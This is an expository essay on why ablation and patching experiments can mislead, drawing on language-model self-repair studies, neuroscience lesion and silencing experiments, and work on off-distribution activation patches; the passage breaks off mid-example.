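Wang and colleagues discovered compensation in language models by accident. To check that they had found every name mover head in GPT-2 small, they ablated the three they knew of at once. The logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads contributed more and the negative name movers suppressed the right name less. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, eight heads were labelled backup name movers because the direct effect of each on the logit difference exceeded a threshold of 2% after the ablation. Only four of them behaved much like name movers.

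A head's *direct effect* is what it adds to the logits through the residual stream, with every other component held at its normal output. Its *total effect* is how much the output changes when a researcher ablates the head and lets later components respond. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the logit of the model's preferred answer. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also deprive later layers of information they need.

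If a layer's direct effect is d, and later layers raise their own contributions by c when it is missing, then

fall in the logit = d − c

Compensation was strongest at middle layers, where it offset about 70% of the ablated layer's contribution to the logit. Ablating a layer that contributed 10 would therefore lower the logit by only about 3.

McGrath and colleagues found that c had two sources. In their main examples, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more and barely affected the others. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that regrew severed heads. The other source was the late MLP layers. These normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call this normal lowering *erasure*. For ablations deeper in the model, more of the compensation came from the MLP layers,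 and at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it did.

They illustrate the difference with two tiny models. In both, u is the input, x normally equals u, and the output is y = x + f(x, u). The two versions of f are

- erasure: f = −x
- self-repair: f = 0 if x equals u, and f = u otherwise

Setting x to 0 does not change y in either model. With erasure, y is always 0, because f cancels whatever x supplies. With self-repair, y is always u, because f contributes nothing until somebody interferes with x, and then supplies u itself. C behaves like f in the self-repair model when an experimenter silences A.

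The 70% figure cannot show whether a backup switches on after the ablation or a later layer always cancels 70% of what the earlier layer adds. Suppose the earlier layer adds 10. If the later layer always cancels 70% of that, the intact total is 10 − 7 = 3, and the ablation lowers it to 0. If a silent backup switches on and supplies 7 instead, the total goes from 10 to 7. The total falls by 3 in both cases, so a researcher has to look at what the later layer does in the intact model to tell them apart.

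It is unclear why a model would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in use. Wang and colleagues had suspected *dropout*, a training method that switches off random units and so rewards redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues found that a model trained without dropout still compensated. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would reward redundancy in the same way.

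In 2024, Rushing and Nanda tested for self-repair in several families of models by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text rather than on one narrow task. Self-repair was widespread but incomplete, and it varied considerably between prompts, sometimes more than making up for the missing head. They identified two mechanisms that contribute to it. One is *anti-erasure*, in which a small set of neurons that normally counteract the head stop doing so when it is removed. The other is normalisation, the step before the logits that divides the residual stream by its overall size.

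Normalisation can hide the effect of removing a component even if the other components don't change what they do. Suppose a head adds 10 to the score for the right answer, the other components add 30, and the stream has size 10. Normalisation divides the total by the stream's size, so the logit is 40 / 10 = 4. Removing the head leaves 30 / 10 = 3 if the size stays the same. If the stream shrinks to 9, the logit is 30 / 9, or about 3.33, so normalisation has restored a third of the drop. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

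### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to step in were already pushing against the ablated component, and that the ablation merely releases them. If so, the components that raised the answer's logit in earlier studies had not detected any loss. To test this, they varied how much of a component's signal they removed instead of removing all of it.

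The researchers asked each model to judge whether a short statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact, and the researchers used only pairs that the model judged correctly. They measured the *verdict margin*, the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one. In each of four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's total effect on the verdict. They call these neurons the *core*.

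They then set the core to different values and expressed each as a dose, λ:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the researcher imposes, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and Δ is its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the prompt shown. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner prompt.

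Ablating two neurons in the same way can give very different doses. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the prompt shown and 0 on the partner. Then m is 2 and Δ is −4, so zero ablation (v = 0) gives a dose of 2 × 2 / (−4) = −1, the same as patching in the partner's value. If a second neuron's activations are 6 and 4, then m is 5 and Δ is −2, and zero ablation gives 2 × 5 / (−2) = −5. This neuron ends up five times as far from the midpoint as the partner's value is. If the researcher shows the other prompt of the pair, zero ablation gives the second neuron a dose of +5, which moves it away from the partner's value. This helps explain why zero ablation did so much damage in the earlier example of a unit that is always 4 or 6.

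Other ablations have similar problems. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average if the data contain equally many true and false statements, but Ahmad and colleagues found individual pairs for which it reached 5.1 in one direction or the other. Resampling from the same kind of data gives a dose near 1 if the replacement comes from a prompt with the same verdict, and near −1 otherwise. Differences in dose could account for some of the variation Rushing and Nanda saw between prompts, although Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text.

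The researchers measured what a later component r contributes at each dose by giving r its value from the partner prompt, with the core there at the same dose, and recording how far the margin fell. They call this fall E. It is positive if r supports the right verdict and negative if r opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose the law

E = own + γλ

where "own" is what r contributes when the core is at the midpoint and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. If γ is positive, r passes on the core's signal and is a *relay*. If γ is negative, r is a *counterweight*.

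One counterweight in Gemma had a γ of −0.727 and, for true statements, an "own" of −0.332. The law then gives

- −1.06 at a dose of 1, in the intact model
- −0.33 at a dose of 0
- +0.40 at a dose of −1

So the neuron pushes against the right verdict in the intact model, pushes against it less as the core's signal fades, and pushes towards it once the signal has reversed. A study that compared only the intact model with an ablated one might have recorded this change as a backup switching on.

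### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that come after the core, each a single neuron or another direction that a layer or head writes to the residual stream. For 68 of them γ was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model, with a median error of 9% of a component's range. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked.

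The held-out test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new doses lie between the old ones and any smooth curve would have done fairly well. Straight segments between neighbouring measurements predicted the new results better than the law did, and a curve through the three original points did better still. The test shows that contributions change gradually with the dose and that a straight line is a reasonable approximation. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the law fails.

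The models' weights provide some independent support. The researchers measured how closely the direction that the core writes to the residual stream matches the direction that each later component reads. The closer the match, the larger the absolute value of γ tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. So γ reflects something in the trained network and is unlikely to be an artefact of the intervention. But the match correlated about as well with a component's contribution in the intact model, and it cannot be used to tell whether a component is a relay or a counterweight.

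The main results come from one task and one position in the text, the token where the model gives its verdict. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the components in advance, by whether they promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence of how common counterweights are in general.

The researchers repeated the experiment on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, so changing the core can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Two others barely responded. The last, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also held the other negative name mover, 10.7, constant. Head 10.7 had been absorbing much of the change.

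### Releasing a counterweight or recruiting a backup

Vaidyanathan and colleagues had studied many of the same heads a few months earlier. They used noising to measure each head's effect (its NIE), first in the otherwise intact model and then with the name movers ablated. The effects of some backup heads rose. Head 10.2 went from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from −0.36, which harms performance, to +0.24. Oddly, the three backups whose effects hardly changed (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) are among the four that behave most like name movers.

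At first sight this is awkward for an account with a single mechanism, but the two sets of measurements agree rather well:

| Head | Change in effect when the name movers are ablated (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) | γ (Ahmad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 (backup) | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 (backup) | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 (backup) | +0.10 | −0.012 (not significant) |
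| 11.9 (backup) | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 (backup) | 0.02 or less either way | −0.018 |
| 10.1 (backup) | 0.02 or less either way | −0.004 (not significant) |

The heads that gained most have the most negative γ, even though the two groups used different corruptions and ablated slightly different sets of heads. Head 9.0 is missing because it is in the same layer as the core, so changing the core cannot affect it. The law allows γ to be close to zero, so the three heads that did not gain are not a serious problem for it.

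The harder question is whether a negative γ means that a head was pushing back all along. The small network shows that it need not. Take A as the core, with x = 1 as the prompt shown and x = 0 as its partner. At dose λ, A equals (1 + λ)/2, so C equals 1 − A, or (1 − λ)/2. On the partner prompt C stays at 0, so replacing C with its partner value removes everything it contributes:

E = ½ − ½λ

C fits the law exactly, with a γ of −½, and would count as a counterweight. But its contribution is 0 at a dose of 1, so it does nothing in the intact network and contributes only as A falls. A straight line rules out a backup that switches on abruptly once most of the signal has gone, but not one whose contribution rises gradually from zero.

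A released counterweight differs from a recruited backup in what it contributes in the intact model. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 lower the logit difference when the name movers are working and raise it when they are missing, as Ahmad and colleagues' account predicts. Head 10.2 helps slightly in the intact model and helps more without the name movers, which looks more like an ordinary backup. On the true-or-false task, the counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues featured from each model clearly pushed against the right verdict before any intervention, but some of the other components they tested had no measurable effect until the core changed. They accept that their results don't rule out the possibility that a component with almost no connection to the core in the intact model could still switch on under ablation.

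The distinction makes little difference when testing whether the name movers matter, because ablating them understates their contribution either way. It matters more when working out what the other heads do. Head 11.2, for example, is named for what it does when the name movers are missing, but in the intact model it makes the right answer less likely.

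## When an intervention disrupts distant parts of the network

Silencing a component can disrupt another component that performs the function being studied, so the silenced one looks essential when it isn't. This is *remote disruption*, and it misleads in the opposite direction from compensation. Neurologists knew of it long before anyone silenced neurons with light. Some symptoms of a brain injury fade within days or weeks, and most physicians around 1900 attributed these to swelling, pressure and changes in blood flow. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow proposed that an undamaged area may also stop working for a while because it has lost its input from the damaged one. He called this *diaschisis* and expected function to return passively as it wore off. Carrera and Tononi, in *Diaschisis*, date the term to 1914, but according to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis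 in a Patient*, von Monakow was using it by 1902 and only settled on the final version of the idea in 1914.

*Layer-specific sensory processing impairment in the primary somatosensory cortex after motor cortex infarction* reports that after a stroke in the motor cortex of mice, the undamaged somatosensory cortex processed sensory signals poorly, then recovered at different rates in different layers. A simulation suggested that the somatosensory cortex had lost inhibition that the motor cortex normally supplies.

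### Rat motor cortex and the songbird's Nif

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) tested whether silencing healthy tissue disrupts distant areas. They suddenly silenced two areas that animals were known to manage without after a lesion.

Otchy and colleagues first studied the motor cortex of rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat develops its own stereotyped paw movement for this. In earlier work from the same laboratory, rats could still perform the skill when tested 5 to 10 days after losing their motor cortex. The researchers injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, and estimated that the drug silenced a much smaller volume than the lesions had destroyed. The rats' success rate fell sharply and their paw movements lost their usual form. When the researchers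 later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, its skill was intact ten days afterwards. Exciting the motor cortex with light for as little as 50 milliseconds also disrupted the skill, although the same light produced no visible movement in a resting rat.

Otchy and colleagues could look more closely in zebra finches, because researchers know much more about the circuit that produces their song. An area called HVC probably generates the song's timing through its own internal activity. It receives excitation from a smaller area, the nucleus interface (Nif). Five birds whose Nif was destroyed on both sides of the brain sang again two days later, and their songs closely resembled the old ones. Five other birds received muscimol in Nif instead. They typically sang within 20 minutes, but the song had broken down into something like a young bird's babbling, with syllable lengths similar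 to those of birds that have lost HVC. Muscimol injected above Nif, nearer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

The researchers then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side with an electric current. In four of eleven birds they destroyed more than 80% of it. HVC's background firing collapsed at once, then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, meaning that it regained nearly two-thirds of the loss in that time. The birds began singing again after about 1.3 hours. Some songs were badly degraded, and even during recognisable ones HVC's activity followed a very different pattern from before. The song had recovered by the second day, and by the third HVC's activity differed from its original pattern by no more than recordings normally drift. HVC's activity changed more when more of Nif was destroyed, so the current itself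 probably didn't cause the change.

Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC neurons adjust themselves to restore their usual level of activity, a process called *homeostasis*. They modelled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons excites the next and Nif adds some excitation along the way. If s is a neuron's input from the previous group, n its input from Nif and θ its threshold, the neuron fires when

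s + n ≥ θ

With s = 8, n = 3 and θ = 10, the neuron fires because its total input of 11 exceeds its threshold. Without Nif, its input is only 8, so it doesn't fire, and if enough neurons fail to fire, the chain slows down or stops. If the neuron gradually lowers its threshold to 8, it can fire without Nif. The model predicted that songs would slow down and break off early just after the lesion, and real songs did both. It made much the same predictions when the neurons strengthened their inputs instead of lowering their thresholds, so the match doesn't show which mechanism real neurons use.

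The case for remote disruption is weaker in the rats, because the researchers did not record from the areas that the motor cortex drives. The rats regained their own idiosyncratic movements without practice, which makes relearning unlikely, but a backup that takes days to become active could also explain their recovery. In the birds, HVC itself returned to its old pattern, so a backup is less needed to explain the recovery. Giulio Tononi, who was not involved in the study, told The Scientist (*Complications of Brain Manipulations*) that one could have suspected such distant effects, but nobody had shown them so explicitly.

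Not every disturbance of Nif has this effect. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that shining light for 200 milliseconds on Nif's nerve endings in HVC, which had been made light-sensitive, did not measurably change the song of four birds. Light on the same nerve endings did change HVC's firing in anaesthetised birds. HVC may therefore tolerate a short disturbance to its input from Nif, even though the complete loss of that input disrupts it at first.

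### Permissive components and the choice of ablation

Nif is *permissive* for singing a learned song, because the song depends on Nif's activity in the short term but gets no essential information from it. Otchy and colleagues call a circuit *instructive* only if it provides information or computation that the system producing the behaviour cannot get elsewhere. Nif may still be instructive for a young bird learning its song, and rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever task even though they can later perform it without one. The effects of damage also depend on the species. Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023) note in *A robust role for motor cortex* that injuries to the motor cortex often leave people with permanent weakness or paralysis, while rats, cats and dogs keep most of their movements even after losing the whole cortex.

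To give the small network a permissive component, let P be a unit fixed at 1 and let the output be

Y = P(A + C)

Setting P to 0 abolishes Y, although P is the same whether x is 0 or 1 and so carries no information about x. Setting P to its mean changes nothing, because its mean is 1. A behaves quite differently:

| Intervention | Y when x = 0 | Y when x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| P set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
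| P set to its mean, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A set to its mean, ½ | ½ | 1 |

Zero ablation makes P look indispensable and A look useless, while mean ablation gives the opposite ranking. Zero ablation removes a component's average level and its variation, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. Mean ablation is therefore better for finding which components supply the information that a behaviour uses. A component that matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation is probably permissive.

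But the mean has to be taken over inputs from the task being studied. If P is 1 throughout this task but 0 on an equal number of other inputs, its mean over all of them is ½, and mean ablation halves Y. A null result from mean ablation also doesn't make it safe to delete P, because the network still needs a constant 1 in its place.

Experimenters who silence brain areas have no counterpart to mean ablation, but they can wait to see whether the rest of the brain adjusts to the loss, as HVC did. Remote disruption does not always resolve, though. *Deficits in Behavioral Functions of Intact Barrel Cortex Following Lesions of Homotopic Contralateral Cortex* describes eight rats with one-sided lesions of the barrel cortex, the part of the somatosensory cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers. When the rats relied on the whiskers that signal to the intact side, the widest gaps they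 could cross were 9 to 17% narrower than before, with no improvement over 70 days. And when an animal does recover, experimenters cannot reverse the lesion to find out why.

### Brief, sustained and brief silencing again

In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations* (2025), Quintana, Bounds and colleagues therefore designed a lesion that they could switch off. The paper first appeared in May 2023 and remains a preprint. They studied the mouse's primary visual cortex, V1, using a task in which mice lick when they see a striped patch on a screen. They varied the patch's contrast and measured the *detection threshold*, roughly the contrast at which a mouse notices the patch half the time.

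Removing V1 from seven mice raised their thresholds, and over the next ten days the mice recovered substantially but not completely. They had also lost many neurons in the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to V1, and that loss might have caused the lasting part of the deficit.

For the reversible version, the researchers gave excitatory neurons in V1 a protein that silences them in blue light. They then tested 13 mice in three stages, with a transition day between each:

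1. For six days, they silenced V1 for about two seconds at a time, on a third of trials. Thresholds rose sharply on those trials.
2. For six days, they kept V1 silenced throughout each session, which lasted 57 minutes on average. The mice recovered much of their sensitivity.
3. They returned to brief silencing and analysed four days of it. The deficit came back on the first day, and by the fourth it was about as large as at the end of the first stage.

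The preprint is inconsistent about how quickly the mice recovered in the second stage. Its text reports a significant improvement on the first full day of sustained silencing, but the legend of the corresponding figure gives different p-values, which indicate no significant improvement that day. The recovery was clear by the sixth day.

Recovery during sustained silencing is compatible with several accounts of V1's role, but they make different predictions about the third stage:

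| Account | When brief silencing resumes |
|---|---|
| V1 is permissive, and another area has adjusted to its absence | No deficit |
| V1 was instructive, but the mice have permanently relearned the task with other circuits | No deficit |
| V1 is instructive, and the mice use other circuits only while it is unavailable | Deficit returns |

Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the default source of information for this task. In the 2023 version, they had concluded that the cortex is the default source for basic sensory tasks in general, but evidence from one area and one task could not support that claim.

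The returning deficit is good evidence against permanent relearning, because circuits that had permanently learned to detect the patch without V1 should have gone on doing so. The argument against homeostasis depends on how long an adjustment lasts. Suppose that V1 is only permissive, like P, and that a downstream area slowly makes up for its absence by an amount h:

Y = (P + h)(A + C)

At first P is 1 and h is 0. During sustained silencing P is 0, and Y recovers as h rises to 1. If h is still 1 when brief silencing resumes, switching P off leaves P + h at 1, and there should be no deficit. But if h has fallen back to 0 by then, the deficit returns, which makes a permissive V1 look instructive.

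Quintana and colleagues could check this because V1 was active for about 23 hours between sessions. If h fell back that quickly, the mice should have performed badly at the start of each sustained session and then improved. They did not, since their hit rate in the first fifth of a session was about the same as at the end of the previous one. If h instead lasted overnight, it should have protected the mice when brief silencing resumed. On the second transition day, the researchers switched from sustained to brief silencing halfway through a session, and the mice already did worse on silenced trials than on the others. (They did not do significantly worse than in the sustained half, so the evidence for such a rapid return is thin. The next day's results are clearer.)

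This check could still miss a very fast adjustment. The first fifth of a session lasts about 11 minutes, so averaging over it might hide an area that adjusted to losing V1 within a minute or two. That area would work during sustained silencing but fail whenever V1 was silenced without warning a second or two before the patch appeared. On the first transition day, the mice did not reliably improve during half a session of sustained silencing, which is evidence against such a fast adjustment unless it became much faster with repetition. Recordings from a downstream area, such as the superior colliculus, could help test this, but Quintana and colleagues recorded only in V1.

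In those recordings, made in three mice, sustained light reduced V1's firing by about 76%, so the mice may have learned to use V1's remaining signal, as well as or instead of other circuits. V1 would still be instructive in that case, but the recovery would be weaker evidence of what the mouse can do without it. The partial recovery after real lesions suggests that other circuits can at least partly compensate for the loss of V1.

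Otchy and colleagues might not call V1 instructive. Their definition requires an instructive area to provide information that is not available elsewhere, and the mice evidently found some elsewhere. Component A in the small network would not meet this requirement either, because C can replace it. Quintana and colleagues care about which source the animal normally uses, which is closer to what a causal role means.

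### Conflicting results for touch and hearing

In *Sensation Movement and Learning in the Absence of Barrel Cortex*, Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018) trained mice to feel for an object with their whiskers and respond with a lever. The researchers report that brief silencing and permanent lesions of the somatosensory cortex both impaired detection at first. The mice with lesions recovered within about two days, and sooner if they returned to the task early. Mice that lost the area before training learned the task normally. The researchers suggest that interfering with the sensory cortex may only temporarily disrupt other structures that can do the task themselves.

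The mice's recovery is weaker evidence of remote disruption than the songbird result, because it depended on practice, and a mouse that needs practice may be learning to use a different circuit. Similarly, the mice that learned without a barrel cortex show that other structures *can* support detection, but not that they do so in an intact mouse.

Other whisker tasks do seem to need the barrel cortex. *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance* reports that destroying the patch of cortex that serves one or two whiskers, about 10,000 neurons, makes mice permanently worse at locating an object, but not at detecting it. By contrast, *A rapid whisker-based decision underlying skilled locomotion in mice* reports that barrel cortex lesions barely affected how eight mice used their whiskers to clear obstacles while running.

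Silencing and lesions can also agree. In *Activity in Barrel Cortex Related to Trace Eyeblink Conditioning*, researchers trained mice to blink in response to a touch on a whisker. When they silenced the barrel cortex during both the touch and the short gap after it, none of four mice learned. Earlier experiments with permanent lesions had given the same result. When they silenced it only during the gap, three mice learned. If the barrel cortex supplied only steady background activity, we might expect silencing it during the gap to impair learning too, though three mice are not many.

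Results from the auditory cortex vary even more. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) compares them across species and methods. Some appear below with the cases already described.

| Area and task | Temporary silencing | Permanent lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Rat motor cortex, timed lever presses | Severe deficit | No deficit after 5 to 10 days |
| Zebra finch Nif, learned song | Severe deficit | Near-normal song after two days |
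| Mouse V1, detecting faint patterns | Severe deficit | Deficit, with partial recovery |
| Mouse barrel cortex, detecting an object | Deficit | Deficit, with recovery in about two days |
| Mouse barrel cortex, learning to blink after a touch | No learning | No learning |
| Rodent auditory cortex, detecting a sound | Mild to severe deficit | No deficit |
| Rodent auditory cortex, telling frequencies apart | Mild to severe deficit | No deficit or a mild one |
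| Carnivore auditory cortex, locating a sound | Severe deficit | Severe deficit |

In rodents, temporary silencing often does more harm than a lesion. Remote disruption could explain this, but some of the severe deficits may instead occur because the drug reached neighbouring areas. Injecting muscimol at four sites mildly impaired the ability to tell frequencies apart, while spreading it over the surface of the cortex severely impaired it.

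Some researchers treat recovery from a permanent lesion as the mark of a permissive area. Slonina and colleagues reply that other circuits could well take over from an area that was instructive to begin with. The animal may also find a different way of solving the task. For example, losing the auditory cortex severely impairs animals at telling rising from falling tones when both sweep through the same frequencies. The deficit is mild when the two ranges only partly overlap, since the animal can then judge by the first or last frequency alone. Recovery is no proof of a permissive role in MT either, since Newsome and colleagues' monkey recovered from a small toxin injection there, although the stimulation experiments suggest that the area is instructive. (The injection may have spared enough of MT to do the job.)

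Lesions and silencing can lead to different outcomes even over the same few hours. Quintana and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice that had learned to tell pure tones apart recovered within hours of auditory cortex lesions, but did not recover during equally long optogenetic silencing. If recovery only required other areas to adjust to a lost input, both groups should have recovered, so a lesion may trigger compensation that silencing does not. Slonina and colleagues raise another possibility about incomplete silencing in general, which, unlike a complete lesion, leaves some activity behind. That activity may resemble normal activity closely enough for later areas to respond to it as a real signal, even if it no longer carries information about the sound.

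## When an intervention creates states the network never reaches

Silencing A in the small network while x is 1 produces a state that the network never reaches on its own. Left alone, the network has only two states, one for each value of x, and C is 0 in both. With A silenced, A is 0 and C is 1. Y is still 1, but its value now comes from C, which normally contributes nothing. What a network does in such an *off-distribution state* may reveal little about how it usually produces the behaviour.

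### The activity manifold

Connections and shared inputs limit which patterns of activity a group of neurons can produce. In a space with one axis for each neuron, the patterns that occur during a simple task tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Jazayeri and Afraz call this surface the *intrinsic manifold*. An *on-manifold* intervention moves activity to another point on the surface, and an *off-manifold* one moves activity away from it. In the Simons Foundation's *In Search of the Cogwheels of the Brain*, Jazayeri gives the example of two neurons that don't normally fire together. If an experimenter makes them do so and the animal does something strange, the result is hard to interpret because the pattern of activity was itself unusual.

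An intervention that ignores the manifold will almost always push activity off it. If the manifold is locally flat and has d dimensions in a space of N neurons, a random push has on average only d/N of its squared length along the manifold. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 neurons, that is 1%. Aiming the push more carefully may not be enough, because the stimulated neurons excite or inhibit others, which changes its direction. A pattern that is natural for the neurons under study can also be unnatural in combination with what the rest of the brain is doing.

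Jazayeri and Afraz consider null results from off-manifold interventions among the least informative. The area may be irrelevant to the behaviour, the experimenter may have changed too few neurons, or the right neurons may have received the wrong pattern. The same ambiguity weakens a double dissociation based on stimulation. If exciting one cell type changes behaviour 1 but not behaviour 2, that cell type may still contribute to behaviour 2 through a pattern that the stimulation didn't reproduce.

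Positive results can be more useful, especially when the experimenter predicted the particular change in behaviour. In 2008, Long and Fee cooled HVC, the area that probably sets the timing of a zebra finch's song. Its activity ran more slowly than normal, but the pattern at each moment remained natural. The song slowed but otherwise kept its overall form, which is good evidence that HVC controls its speed. By contrast, when Hofer and colleagues stimulated single cones in the human retina in 2005, people reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen. Jazayeri and Afraz suspect that researchers who had started with such experiments might have missed the basic principle that colour vision depends on three types of cone.

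### Patches made from natural values

Activation patching seems to avoid the problem, since it uses only values that the network itself produced. But two natural values can make an unnatural pair, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose that the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius r. Take one state at a displacement (u₁, u₂) from the centre and another at (v₁, v₂), and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. The new state's distance from the centre is

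√(u₁² + v₂²)

If the two original states are at (r, 0) and (0, r), both on the edge of the disc, the patched state is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the furthest natural state.

Grant and colleagues prove a general version. When the natural states fill a convex region, meaning one without holes or dents, every patch stays inside only if the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where any natural value of one unit can occur with any natural value of the others. In any other convex region, some patches must land outside, but the proof doesn't show that most do. If both states are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, only about 9% of patches land outside it.

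Grant and colleagues also measured three kinds of intervention in language models from the Llama family:

- *mean-difference patching*, which adds the difference between a model's average activations in two conditions;
- reconstruction by a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few features;
- *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction, or a larger subspace, until patching along it changes the model's answers as a hypothesis predicts.

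Grant and colleagues compared sets of natural and altered activations by *earth mover's distance*, the average distance points in one set must move to match the other. For all three interventions, this was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Even reconstruction, which only attempts to copy the activation, moved it measurably. They point out that these shifts don't by themselves show that the methods gave wrong answers.

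### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Whether the shift matters depends on what later layers do with it. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the layer's output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence *harmless*, at least for claims about the layer's output. A divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs, or if it changes behaviour on inputs that the researcher hasn't tested. The same change can be harmless to one claim and pernicious to another.

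Their synthetic example has four activations, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and the network answers "yes" if the score is above 0. The network has two natural "yes" states and two natural "no" states. A researcher tries to turn "no" into "yes" by adding the difference between the two averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

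| State | h₁ to h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "yes" | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second "yes" | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First "no" | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second "no" | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First "no", patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second "no", patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

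Both patches change the answer to "yes", so a researcher looking only at the answers would count both as successes. But the first patch works entirely through unit 3, which is silent in every natural state. Grant and colleagues call this a *hidden pathway*. C is also a hidden pathway when an experimenter silences A.

The first patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a layer that receives a context signal and can give a third answer. The patched state still gives "yes" without the signal, but it gives the third answer when the signal is 0.9. None of the four natural states gives the third answer at that signal. A researcher would have to test every context to rule out such effects, which is rarely feasible.

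To confirm that the first patch worked by leaving the natural region, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest point between the two "yes" states. This point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0, and the answer returns to "no". But the network never reaches this state either. Moving the second patched state in the same way leads to the same point and also undoes its effect, even though that patch worked through unit 1, as a natural "yes" can. Losing an effect this way is therefore weak evidence that it came from a hidden pathway.

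### The counterfactual latent loss

Grant and colleagues' remedy is to penalise unnatural states while training a direction with DAS. Suppose a patch should give one variable the value it has on another input and leave a second variable unchanged. The researchers find natural inputs on which both variables already have the desired values, and average the activations on those inputs to get a target t. If p is the patched activation, the *counterfactual latent loss* is

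½‖p − t‖² − ½ cos(p, t)

The first term penalises distance from the target and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The penalty affects only the choice of direction, because the model's weights stay fixed.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful. Grant and colleagues then used synthetic data with ten classes to compare directions trained only on the network's answers with directions trained only on the penalty. The penalty reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the success rate was above 99% either way. Directions trained on the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variation in success on new classes, but these runs used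 three different training objectives, so the distance may not have caused the differences in success.

The method needs a correct list of variables and natural inputs with the desired combination of values. The language model's dataset contained few such inputs, so the researchers had to generate more. If two variables never take a given combination of values naturally, the method has no target for that combination. Yet these are the cases where an intervention is most needed to separate the variables. The target may also be unnatural, since it is an average, like the midpoint between the two "yes" states. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden pathway may still open even if the divergence is smaller.

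### The dispute over patched directions

A patch along a single direction can produce exactly the expected behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. If h is the activation on the current input, h′ the activation on another input and v a direction of length 1, the patch is

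h_new = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃

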